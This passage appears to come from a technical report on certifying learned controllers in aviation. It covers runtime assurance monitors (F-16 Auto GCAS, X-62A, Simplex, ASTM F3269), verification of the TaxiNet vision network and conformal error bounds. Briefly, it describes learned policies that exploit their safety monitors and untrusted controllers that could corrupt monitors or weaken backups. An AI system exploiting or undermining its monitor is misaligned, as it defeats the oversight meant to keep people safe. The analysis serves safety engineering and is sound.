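All the proofs above need equations for the plant. If engineers have no equations they trust, they can record transitions, which are pairs of a state and the state that followed it, and check that the certificate meets its conditions on each pair. Mandal and colleagues describe the hope that violations will become rarer as the data grow. By itself this is testing, with the advantage that each sample tests one step rather than a whole flight.

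With extra assumptions, the samples can prove that V falls by enough at every state. Suppose that V must fall by at least ε at each step, that the size of the fall changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, and that no state is farther than δ from a sample. If V falls by at least ε + Lδ at every sample, it falls by at least ε everywhere. Halving δ halves the extra margin Lδ, but it takes 16 times as many samples for planar docking and 64 times as many in three dimensions. The engineers also have to justify L, which depends on how sharply the real craft responds to a change of state. A finite number of samples can show that a proposed L is too small but can't show that it is large enough, so the engineers also need some knowledge of the physics.

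## The F-16 and the X-62A, and a trusted backup for an untrusted controller

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor watches an untrusted controller and overrides it before the system becomes unsafe. One form, the docking filters, corrects each command as little as possible. In the other main form, called Simplex, the monitor leaves the controller alone until the last safe moment and then switches to a separate backup. The US Air Force has flown a system that works this way on its F-16 fighters since 2014. Engineers built it to override pilots, and it contains no learned part, so its record is evidence about monitors and backups but not direct evidence about learned controllers.

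### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant for pilots who fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Such crashes cause 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. Predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, by rolling its wings level and pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity).
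2. Compare that path with a map of terrain heights stored on board.
3. If the path only just clears the terrain, take over and fly the recovery.
4. Once the aircraft is clear, hand control back to the pilot.

The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the system.

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science reports that the pilots in two other saves, over Nevada, also regained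 consciousness and helped. The test programme is therefore better evidence of what the system can do alone. Air Combat Command counts 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, without a failure.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This is the latest official count, but it is undated. The manufacturer counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, figures a company executive repeats in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The F-35 also has the system, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

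*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains that the developers ranked the system's requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's main purpose, but it comes last for two reasons. A pilot may fly for a whole career without needing the system, while it runs on every flight and could cause an accident on any of them, for example by pulling up into another aircraft in formation. Pilots would also switch off a system that kept interrupting normal flying, and it could not prevent collisions while it was off.

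### When to take over

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees at a speed V of 200 metres per second. It takes t = 1.5 seconds to detect the danger, roll level and build up the pull, and during that time the aircraft keeps diving at the same angle. It then pulls up at n = 5 g. About 1 g of this only supports the aircraft's weight, so about 4 g bends the path upwards. If the speed stays constant and γ is the dive angle, the height lost is roughly

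V·t·sin γ + V²(1 − cos γ)/((n − 1)g)
= 200 × 1.5 × 0.5 + 40,000 × 0.134/39.2
= 150 + 137

or about 290 metres. More than half of it goes before the pull-up starts, so a faster reaction saves more height than a harder pull. Cutting the delay by half a second saves 50 metres, while pulling at 6 g instead of 5 g saves 27. A 60-degree dive at the same speed needs about 770 metres.

If the system triggered at exactly 290 metres, any error in the terrain map or the altitude would cause a crash, so designers add a margin. But with a larger margin, the system also triggers for pilots who are about to recover by themselves. The table compares several margins for an alert pilot who plans to start a 5 g pull-up at 350 metres. With no delay, he would bottom out more than 200 metres above the ground.

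| Margin | Trigger height | Extra delay it can absorb | Alert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 290 m | None | Not interrupted |
| 50 m | 340 m | 0.5 s | Not interrupted |
| 100 m | 390 m | 1 s | Interrupted |
| 200 m | 490 m | 2 s | Interrupted |

No setting works equally well for every kind of flying. A version for light aircraft activated unnecessarily on more than 30 per cent of flights in one evaluation, particularly around airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose.

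A designer could choose a larger margin for a learned controller than for a pilot, because a pilot annoyed by unneeded pull-ups might switch the monitor off and a learned controller wouldn't. The larger margin would reduce performance, since the controller couldn't fly as low. Unneeded pull-ups near other aircraft would be as dangerous as they are with a pilot.

### Learned policies on the X-62A

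The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force used for decades to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA, the US defence research agency, chose it for its Air Combat Evolution programme. Developers trained dogfighting policies by reinforcement learning in simulation, then began flying them on the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human pilot in an ordinary F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

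Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could switch off the policies. The aircraft's test equipment also disengages experimental software automatically if the aircraft exceeds preset limits. The policies had to follow the Air Force's training rules for dogfights, which include a minimum distance between aircraft and a minimum altitude. Officials reported no violations of those rules and said that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the policies during the dogfights. This was an improvement on DARPA's 2020 simulated contest, in which the winning policy beat a human pilot 5–0, partly with head-on gun attacks that the training rules forbid.

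The clean record is better evidence about the policies than about the protection, because flights that never needed the backup didn't test it. The last line of protection was also a trained safety pilot, and an applicant can't write requirements for a pilot's judgement and then build it into an unmanned aircraft.

When DARPA announced the results in April 2024, it reported 21 flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, far too many if each change required repeating a full verification. With runtime assurance, engineers verify the monitor and the backup and don't have to repeat that work when the untrusted controller changes, which Hobbs and colleagues consider one of the main attractions of the approach. DARPA's total doesn't separate changes to the policies from changes to the software around them, so it's unclear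 how much the X-62A programme benefited from this.

In 2025 Saab and the German company Helsing flew an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter, also with a safety pilot aboard. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI agent on the X-62A carried out 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights in April 2026. Earlier tests relied more on simulated target data, but this agent used a live infrared sensor and had to cope with real sensor errors. The Air Force plans to add a new radar and more computing power to the X-62A. A second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, is more relevant to certification. Engineers installed another company's agent and evaluated safety rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators. Ryan gives no figures for how often the rules intervened or whether they ever failed.

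Cofer describes a demonstration in which an automatic backup protected a learned function. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around an approaching aircraft. Monitoring software from Collins Aerospace predicted where each route would lead and where the other aircraft would go, then chose a route. The team also ran the demonstration with a deliberately defective network, which tests the architecture better than a good network would because it gives the monitor errors to detect.

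### The Simplex argument

Researchers proposed the Simplex architecture for control systems in the late 1990s. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to Seto and colleagues in 1998 and to Sha in 2001, who called the idea using "simplicity to control complexity". The case for it rests on five premises:

1. The monitor detects danger while there is still time to act.
2. The backup can recover from every state in which the monitor may call it.
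3. The untrusted controller can't corrupt the monitor, the backup or the switch between them.
4. The monitor and the backup have correct estimates of the aircraft's state.
5. Switching does no harm.

If all five hold, the aircraft stays safe whatever the untrusted controller does. Let S be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. Let R(x) be the set of states the aircraft could reach from its present state x, under any commands from the untrusted controller, before the monitor has checked again and the backup has taken control. The monitor leaves the untrusted controller in charge only while all of R(x) lies inside S. When a check fails, the previous check still guarantees that the aircraft will be in S when the backup takes over. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it applies equally to a pilot, a formula and a large neural network.

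Allowing for "any commands" makes the calculation more demanding. In the dive above, the aircraft held a steady 30 degrees for 1.5 seconds. If a badly trained network pushed the nose down to 45 degrees in that time, which a fighter can do, the aircraft would lose about 480 metres instead of 290. A monitor built around what pilots normally do would trigger much too late. The designer can either make the monitor trigger earlier or make R(x) smaller by limiting how hard the network may manoeuvre.

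One objection to relying on a monitor to detect danger in time is that it detects only what its designers thought of. Auto GCAS does not detect other aircraft, so Lockheed Martin and the US government had to develop a separate system for mid-air collisions. The usual reply is to add monitors and restrict operation to the conditions they cover. In a procedure described by Nagarajan and colleagues, engineers list the intended operating conditions of the untrusted function, such as its range of speeds, and check that each one has both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can deal with it. If either is missing, they have to develop one or prohibit operation in that condition. This works well for known hazards, but the list may be incomplete, as in any validation. The monitors may also conflict, for example when one calls for a climb to avoid a hill and another calls for a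 descent to avoid an aircraft. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, extended the fighter work to a highly autonomous aircraft, and Nagarajan and colleagues report that the same group has proposed settling such conflicts by comparing the risks.

The backup's ability to recover is hard to establish because a state can obey every rule and still be unrecoverable, as when a docking craft has less than its stopping distance left. For an aircraft, computing all of S may be impossible. A monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state, as Auto GCAS does, and switch to the backup when the simulated recovery only just succeeds. The simulation must be accurate, though. If icing or damage reduces the available pull from 5 g to 4 g, the recovery needs 45 metres more than predicted.

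The untrusted controller can also weaken the backup, without breaking any rule, by slowing the aircraft. Lift grows with the square of speed, so if the wings can give at most 5 g at 200 metres per second, they can give only 1.8 g at 120. By the same formula, recovering from a 30-degree dive takes about 340 metres of height at the lower speed, more than at the higher one. A monitor that predicts the recovery from the current speed would catch this, but one with a fixed trigger height would not. Some situations have no good backup. A fighter above flat ground can nearly always pull up, but an airliner a few metres above the runway with little fuel left may not be able to abandon its landing. Hobbs and colleagues accept that runtime assurance is not appropriate everywhere.

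Engineers can run the untrusted controller on a separate computer, as NASA did on the F-15, but it could still corrupt the other parts through the messages it sends them. An unchecked malformed message could crash the monitor, for example. In an early draft of the current ASTM standard, the untrusted function's output went straight into both the monitor and the switch, and the working group was discussing whether to check it first. A learned controller also shouldn't have the override that an F-16 pilot has, since the architecture protects against that controller's mistakes.

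A policy trained together with its monitor may learn to exploit it, as some of the docking policies did with their filters. The strict safety argument still holds, because the monitor is designed to handle any command. In practice, however, the backup takes over much more often than its designers expected, and each use is another opportunity for it to fail. Penalising interventions during training, as in the docking study, reduces the problem.

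State estimates are probably the weakest of the five premises in practice. If the monitor's height reading is 60 metres too high, it will trigger 60 metres too late, and if the same faulty sensor feeds the network, the network may be flying the aircraft into the ground. Better software in the monitor won't help. The standard's solution is to compare independent measurements with each other and with a model of how the aircraft can move. For example, a height from satellite navigation should equal the height above ground from a radar altimeter plus the terrain height on the map. If they disagree by 60 metres, the monitor can treat all three as unreliable and trigger early. This works only if the measurements are independent. Cameras are harder to check because no simple model predicts what a correct image should look like.

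Switching can cause an accident too. The backup may start with a sudden command that overstresses the aircraft or sends it towards somebody else, which is why Auto GCAS puts "do no harm" first. Switching can also lead to chattering, in which the monitor returns control the moment the aircraft is clear, a faulty network immediately dives again, and the two alternate for minutes. Designers can require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it, such as 200 metres instead of 50, or leave the backup in charge for the rest of the flight. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard treats repeated use of the backup in one mission as a possible sign that the untrusted function is not working properly. Leaving the backup in charge stops the chattering, but the backup must then be able to land the aircraft, which takes a much more capable program than pulling up does.

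### Which parts need the highest assurance

The standard ASTM F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, sets out this architecture for unmanned aircraft. The 2021 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, calls the untrusted part the "complex function". This may be a learned controller or simply a commercial product without the usual development records. The trusted parts around it are an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. They must meet the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the function as a whole needs level A, all the trusted parts need level A, while the complex function may have no formal assurance. The trusted parts can be short, conventional programs, so ordinary DO-178C methods work for them.

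Civil aviation has long accepted part of this reasoning. DO-178B allows engineers to give a monitored function the software level assigned to loss of that function, provided the monitor has the level of the original hazard, covers the relevant faults and is independent of the function. If losing the network means a safe but inconvenient diversion, the network could be level D. SAE's guideline for developing aircraft systems, ARP4754A, is stricter. When two independent functions protect against a catastrophic failure and one is at level A, the other may not go below level C. For a hazardous failure, one must be at level B and the other may go down to D.

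Cofer points out that level D treats software as a black box, which engineers test against its requirements with little attention to its internals. A network can meet that standard, but level C adds low-level requirements and statement coverage, neither of which works for a network. So a trusted backup may already solve most of the problem for functions whose failure is hazardous or less severe. For catastrophic ones, the applicant would have to persuade the authority to relax the lower limit or accept other evidence for the network.

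The arithmetic is also a reason not to leave the network completely unassured. Suppose the network brings the aircraft to the trigger once in 100 flight hours, and the monitor or backup fails once in 10,000 activations. The aircraft would then crash once in a million hours, a thousand times the ceiling for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that ceiling with the same protection, the network could reach the trigger only once in 100,000 hours. Tests of the protection alone can't easily make up the difference. If Auto GCAS failed once in 1,000 activations, it would still have about a 19 per cent chance of completing 1,670 test recoveries without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that runtime assurance should add confidence, not replace all confidence in the primary controller.

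The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic creates a similar difficulty. If the authority assumes that an unassured network will eventually misbehave, a broken monitor is the only other failure needed for a crash. The applicant might need two monitors and two backups, or enough evidence about the network to count its misbehaviour as a separate failure. Either would make the design more complicated than it looks in the diagram.

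Neither fighter sets a precedent for civil certification, because the US Air Force approves its own aircraft. ASTM is not a regulator, so following F3269 does not establish compliance until a regulator accepts the standard for that project. The 2017 edition stated in its scope that applicants were expected to use it as a means of compliance, but the 2021 scope omits that sentence. The standard also notes that, when the committee wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. One of Nagarajan's co-authors was an FAA software specialist, which shows that the agency took part in the discussion but not that it accepted the standard.

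European rules offer an easier route for drones in the EU's "specific" category, where the requirements depend on the risk of the particular operation. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest using a monitor to enforce the limits that keep this risk low, such as a maximum height or a permitted area. The monitor can do this without evaluating the network's decisions. For example, it can check whether the drone is still over the empty field where the operator said it would be, and end the flight there if necessary.

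## Taxiing by camera, and the problem of specifying perception

The controllers in the earlier cases received numbers such as a distance or a speed. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, receives a camera image of a runway or taxiway and has to work out where the aircraft is. It estimates the crosstrack error p, which is the sideways distance from the centre line, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between the aircraft and the line. A hand-written rule then steers. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, analysed a small version with the rule

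φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

where φ is the steering angle, the hats mark estimates, distances are in metres and angles in degrees. (This is Sydney Katz. Guy Katz was the first author of Reluplex.) If the aircraft is 2 metres right of the line and points 5 degrees further right, the rule steers 3.7 degrees to the left. At the taxi speed of 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the aircraft then turns left at about 3.7 degrees per second.

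Any error in the estimates changes the steering angle and therefore the aircraft's path. If the network always estimated the heading 8 degrees too high, the aircraft would settle 4.8 metres from the line, where the rule's two terms cancel and the steering angle is zero. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports average errors of 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading for a larger TaxiNet tested on 11,108 images. Those errors vary from image to image, so they would partly cancel out, but they are large enough to matter on a taxiway that extends 8 metres to either side of the line.

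Boeing has continued to work on automated taxiing, though not necessarily with TaxiNet. Boeing (2025) describes tests on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, in which the pilots on board mostly kept their hands off the controls. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated machine-learning taxi systems in a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), to help establish what regulators should require.

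### Why nobody can write the requirement over pixels

A reasonable requirement would be that the estimates are within 1 metre and 5 degrees of the truth for every image of a runway. To check this, a verifier needs an exact region of inputs, as it had for the ACAS Xu networks, and "every image of a runway" doesn't define one. The small TaxiNet takes images of 8 by 16 grey pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, and nearly all of them look like static. To pick out the runway images, engineers would need an exact rule for deciding whether 128 brightness values show a runway and from what position, and they would hardly need the network if they had one.

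Many researchers have instead proved robustness to small pixel changes, showing that the estimate for a given image barely moves when every pixel changes by at most some amount ε. Katz and colleagues object that this covers noise but misses changes such as lighting and skid marks. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a skid mark darkens six pixels by 0.5. A proof with ε = 0.02 would not cover the skid mark. Raising ε to 0.5 would, but every possible image is within 0.5 of a uniform grey one, so the network would have to give that grey image the right answer for every position on the runway at once.

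A robust network can also be useless, since one that outputs "on the centre line, pointing straight" for every camera image passes the robustness test for any ε.

### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second network that generates runway images. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, with offsets up to 11 metres and headings up to 30 degrees. They then trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from collected ones. The generator also takes two extra inputs, called latent variables, which account for differences between images from the same state, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

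Feeding the generator's output into TaxiNet forms a single network with four inputs instead of 128. These inputs are offset, heading and the two latent variables, and all have simple ranges, so forward reachability works again. Katz and colleagues divided the offsets and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, they calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell could produce with any latent values. They then used those angles to find the cells the aircraft could enter next.

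From any offset on the runway and any heading within 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centre line, where the aircraft then stays. The analysis could not rule out the aircraft leaving the runway from some starting states near the edge. These are probably real failures, because an aircraft half a metre from the edge and pointing 10 degrees outwards reaches it in 0.6 seconds, too soon for much steering to take effect.

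The proof covers every image the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match the camera's. Katz and colleagues measured this by finding the closest generated image for each collected one. The worst match for their chosen generator showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. A generator trained differently did much worse because it had learned to produce only the gaps between the dashes. A proof based on that generator would have been just as valid mathematically but would have left out much of the runway.

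Two features of the design weaken the result. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of latent values from ±1 to ±0.8 after the first verification runs, because they found that extreme values often gave distorted images. They report that this hardly affected the match with the collected images, but they changed what the proof covers after seeing results. Also, a close match in pixels doesn't guarantee a close match in TaxiNet's estimates. Proving the property for every image within the measured distance of a drawn one could fix this, but Katz and colleagues leave combining drawn images with noise to future work.

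*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) later made the calculation much more precise by analysing two control steps at once, which reduced the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240. The paper also applies the method to a car that brakes for an obstacle, where rounding to whole cells introduces more error. A car travelling at 0.3 metres per second moves 1.5 centimetres in one step of 0.05 seconds, but a one-step analysis has to allow for a move into the next cell, 60 centimetres closer. After 100 steps, or five seconds, it can't rule out that the car has covered 60 metres. Cai and colleagues could not prove any state safe when they analysed one step at a time, but with three steps at once they proved 2,669 of 10,000 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

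In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett settled all 10,000 cells, with 6,536 proved safe and 3,464 unsafe. Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any network, because even full braking can't stop the car in time from about 32 per cent of the states. This took 1,043 hours on graphics processors. For a version with colour images, they settled over 80 per cent of the cells, but only after replacing the part of the controller that estimates the distance. The replacement had an average error of 0.38 metres, against 0.17 for the original design. In ten hours the verifier could prove 120 cells with the replacement and only 10 with the original, so a developer may have to choose between the more accurate network and the one that is easier to verify.

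Akinwande and colleagues also built a better stand-in for the camera. Its latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, so an engineer can state in ordinary terms which conditions a proof covers. It was more accurate on runway images than the earlier generators and had far fewer weights. But they trained and tested it on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

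### Measured error rates in place of the camera

Păsăreanu and colleagues did not model images at all. They replaced the camera and TaxiNet together with a table of how often the network is right or wrong in each situation. They sorted headings into straight, left and right, sorted offsets into five classes, and counted the network's answers for the 11,108 images. The heading results were:

| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
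|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They combined these rates with simple models of the steering and the aircraft's movement to form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. A probabilistic model checker then calculated the exact probability that the chain reaches a bad state, meaning that the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off its direction. The size of TaxiNet makes no difference to this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

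Two steps of the chain can be worked out by hand. An aircraft on the line and pointing straight is steered right with probability 0.27, mostly because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". It is then right of the line and pointing right. From there, the network's errors cause another right turn with probability 0.037, which counts as exceeding 35 degrees in the model. The aircraft therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 35 degrees in this way after two decisions. The model's turns are very coarse, so this figure is useful for comparing designs but is not a forecast for a real aircraft.

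One such comparison concerns a check that runs before the system uses the network's answer. Păsăreanu and colleagues looked for patterns inside the network that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image triggers one of these patterns, the system rejects it and takes another. It aborts after ten rejections in a row. With the check, the same two-step calculation gives about 0.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

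The check is far from perfect. Of the 1,983 images it rejected, the network had put the heading in the right class for 840. It also accepted about two thirds of the images with the wrong heading class. This comparison is a little unfair because the check targets large errors rather than wrong classes, but it shows how much error the steering still has to tolerate.

The analysis assumes that the images are independent samples from fixed conditions. In the chain, errors at different steps are therefore independent, but glare that causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next. The network classifies "right" as "left" in 10.7 per cent of images. Three such errors in a row have a probability of 0.1 per cent if they are independent, and up to 10.7 per cent if they share a lasting cause. Likewise, the ten rejections would cause an abort about three times in 100 million if they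 were independent, but one dirty lens could cause all ten.

The measured rates also have statistical error. No image of an aircraft pointing left was read as "right", but with 2,101 images the true rate could still be as high as 0.14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, but only for up to four steps, because longer calculations exceeded their two-hour limit. Even then, they had to leave out the types of error that never occurred in the data. In the one case where they could include them, doing so changed the results very little.

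### Monitors that slow or stop the aircraft

Collins Aerospace took a third approach in Assured Autonomy, a DARPA research programme. Its engineers accepted that TaxiNet might be wrong and put it inside the switching architecture used for untrusted flight controllers. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes several monitors that estimate the offset without the network:

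- The GPS monitor adds up sideways velocity over time. It is the preferred one, but its errors accumulate. A velocity error of 0.05 metres per second becomes 3 metres in a minute.
- The vision monitor finds the centre line with conventional edge detection. The system also uses it to reset the GPS estimate.
- The inertial monitor adds up accelerations, and the system uses it only when the other two are unavailable. An error of 0.01 m/s² becomes half a metre in ten seconds and 18 metres in a minute.

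A selector picks the monitor with the most confident estimate. If the aircraft is heading for danger, a contingency manager commands it to slow down or halt. Slowing down gives the network time to recover and shortens the stopping distance. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. If it points 10 degrees off the line, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways while stopping, compared with about half a metre at half the speed. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

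The engineers tested the design with deliberately bad networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer doesn't report how many runs or interventions there were, so the demonstrations show that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

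The programme also tested the system live on a small aircraft. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the system stopped the aircraft when somebody obscured the camera feed or added noise to it, and steered around an obstacle. The agency's programme manager said important work remained before the technology could be used in the real world.

Cofer raises the question of whether the monitors and the backup can really be simpler to verify than the network. If conventional edge detection can find the centre line well enough to check TaxiNet, it could perhaps steer the aircraft by itself. The best answer is that checking takes less accuracy than steering. A monitor that measures the offset to within 3 metres can keep an aircraft on a runway 20 metres wide, but would be poor at guiding it along the centre line. Stopping is also an unusually good backup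 on the ground, but an aircraft stopped on an active runway is a hazard, so the design also had to avoid unnecessary stops.

### Conformal prediction as a bound on the error

Engineers could also analyse the steering rule without images if they knew how large TaxiNet's errors can get. Conformal prediction gives such a bound from a sample of measured errors. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain the method. Collect n images with known positions, which need to be separate from the training images, and record the size of the network's error on each. Choose an acceptable failure probability δ. Sort the errors and take the one in position

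⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this error C. The next error will be no larger than C with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 999 and δ = 0.01, the position is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so C is the 990th smallest error.

To prove this, we rank the new error together with the 999 old ones, from smallest to largest. If nothing distinguishes the new error from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the 990 smallest with probability 990/1,000. The proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution.

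Suppose the error bounds are 1 metre for offset and 5 degrees for heading. Constant errors within those bounds would make the aircraft settle at most 4 metres from the line, since the heading error contributes up to 0.44 × 5/0.74, or about 3 metres, and the offset error adds up to 1. Engineers can check errors that vary over time with the closed-loop methods for numerical controllers.

The position can't be larger than n, so n + 1 must be at least 1/δ. With 50 images and δ = 0.01, the formula gives the 51st smallest of 50 errors, which doesn't exist, so the only valid bound is infinity. A δ of 0.01 requires at least 99 images, and a δ of 10⁻⁹ requires almost a billion. The probability is also per image, so with one image per second and δ = 0.01, about 36 errors per hour may exceed the bound.

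The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 1 per cent of the images have strong glare, the network could exceed C on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for glare, but only with enough glare images.

### What exchangeability rules out

Exchangeability is the requirement that nothing distinguishes the new error from the old ones. Formally, the joint probability distribution of all the errors must stay the same when their order changes. Independent samples from fixed conditions satisfy this. A thousand consecutive images from one sunny morning don't represent other mornings, because they share the same light and patch of runway.

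Feedback breaks exchangeability even when the weather stays the same. Suppose a pilot steers while engineers collect the images, so the aircraft stays close to the line. When TaxiNet steers instead, its errors affect which images come next. An error moves the aircraft away from the line, where the network was trained on fewer examples and may make a larger error. New weather breaks exchangeability more directly, so errors measured on a dry runway do not bound errors in snow.

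Several repairs are possible, and each requires something extra:

- Treat a whole taxi run as one sample and record its largest error. With 999 runs, the 990th smallest value bounds the error throughout a new run with 99 per cent probability. This handles errors that persist from image to image, and feedback too if TaxiNet steers in all the runs. But any change to the controller then requires new runs.
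- Give more weight to the samples that resemble service conditions. If pilots taxi at dusk twice as often as the sample suggests, errors at dusk count double. This cannot help with snow if the sample contains none.
- Allow for a limited change. If service conditions alter the probability of any event by at most 0.005, taking the 995th smallest error instead of the 990th restores the 99 per cent guarantee. The engineers have to justify the 0.005.
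- Adjust the bound in service, raising it after each error that exceeds it. This can keep the long-run failure rate near δ in any weather, but it needs the true position soon afterwards, and all the failures may fall within one foggy hour.

### Images outside the data

Most of this evidence wouldn't apply to a snow-covered centre line. The generator can't produce images of one, the table of error rates doesn't include it, and the calibration sample has no errors for it. The Collins demonstrations suggest that a less extreme change, such as a different time of day, can also put the evidence out of range. Katz and colleagues list other times of day and other weather as future work, so their proof wouldn't cover an afternoon that looks very different from their simulated images. The GPS and inertial monitors are the exception, because they work without the camera.

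One reply is to add an out-of-domain monitor, which checks whether an image resembles the training data. Collins used one to decide when the network could take over again after a slowdown or halt. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, which he wrote with Schumann, connects statistical analysis of a similar system with EASA's objectives for machine learning. Such monitors are worth having, but they bring back the original problem, because nobody can define "resembles the training data" exactly either. The network may also handle an unusual image correctly or misread a familiar-looking one. An applicant would need examples of dangerous images to measure how often the monitor misses them.

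Redundant sensors are a stronger reply if they fail for different reasons. Fog affects TaxiNet and the conventional vision monitor together because both need to see the centre line. Fog doesn't affect GPS, but signals reflected from buildings can. The GPS monitor also needs an accurate runway database, so it could give wrong readings even in clear weather if an airport repaints its centre line in a different place.

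The most practical reply is to narrow the operating conditions. An applicant could ask for approval to taxi only on certain dry runways, in daylight and at no more than 5 metres per second. A sample of images can represent those conditions much better than it can represent all airports in all weather. The crew can check most of the limits without the camera, using the clock, the weather report and the aircraft's position, and taxi by hand when a limit isn't met.

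Narrower conditions also make it easier to say whether the data are complete. Cofer suggests measuring coverage by scenario instead of by pixel. Engineers would list conditions such as sun angle, cloud and runway markings and generate images for the combinations. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* takes this approach, searching simulated runway scenarios for failures and then retraining TaxiNet. Six conditions with ten values each give a million combinations, which is a lot to simulate but can be counted. The list can still omit something, such as tyre marks or a freshly repaired surface, and the simulator may draw the listed conditions badly. An applicant therefore has to argue that the list is adequate, as one part of showing that the whole system is safe. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) address that larger task for a system at the highest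 assurance level in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*.

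## The Recommended Cruise Level network, and what aviation approval asks for

The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on what evidence would show that one neural network complies with the agency's rules. The network performs the Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) function, which suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. The agreement is a useful precedent for evidence about data and training, but a weak one for learned controllers because the network does not control the aircraft.

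### A network that gives advice

An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most efficient altitude usually rises during the flight. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the conventional algorithm for calculating that altitude as computationally intensive. Collins trained a compact network, the Recommended Cruise Level (RCL) network, to do the same job. According to *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), Collins engineer Kyle Ford told an industry conference that RCL was not a new capability. Collins chose a modest function because it wanted to test the route to certification.

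The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, asks air traffic control for permission and then selects the new altitude. Because the pilot always decides, RCL is classified as level D, the level for failures with minor effects. The pilot goes through this process only a few times on most flights. A learned altitude hold that moves the elevator 20 times a second would issue 72,000 commands an hour, too many for any pilot to review.

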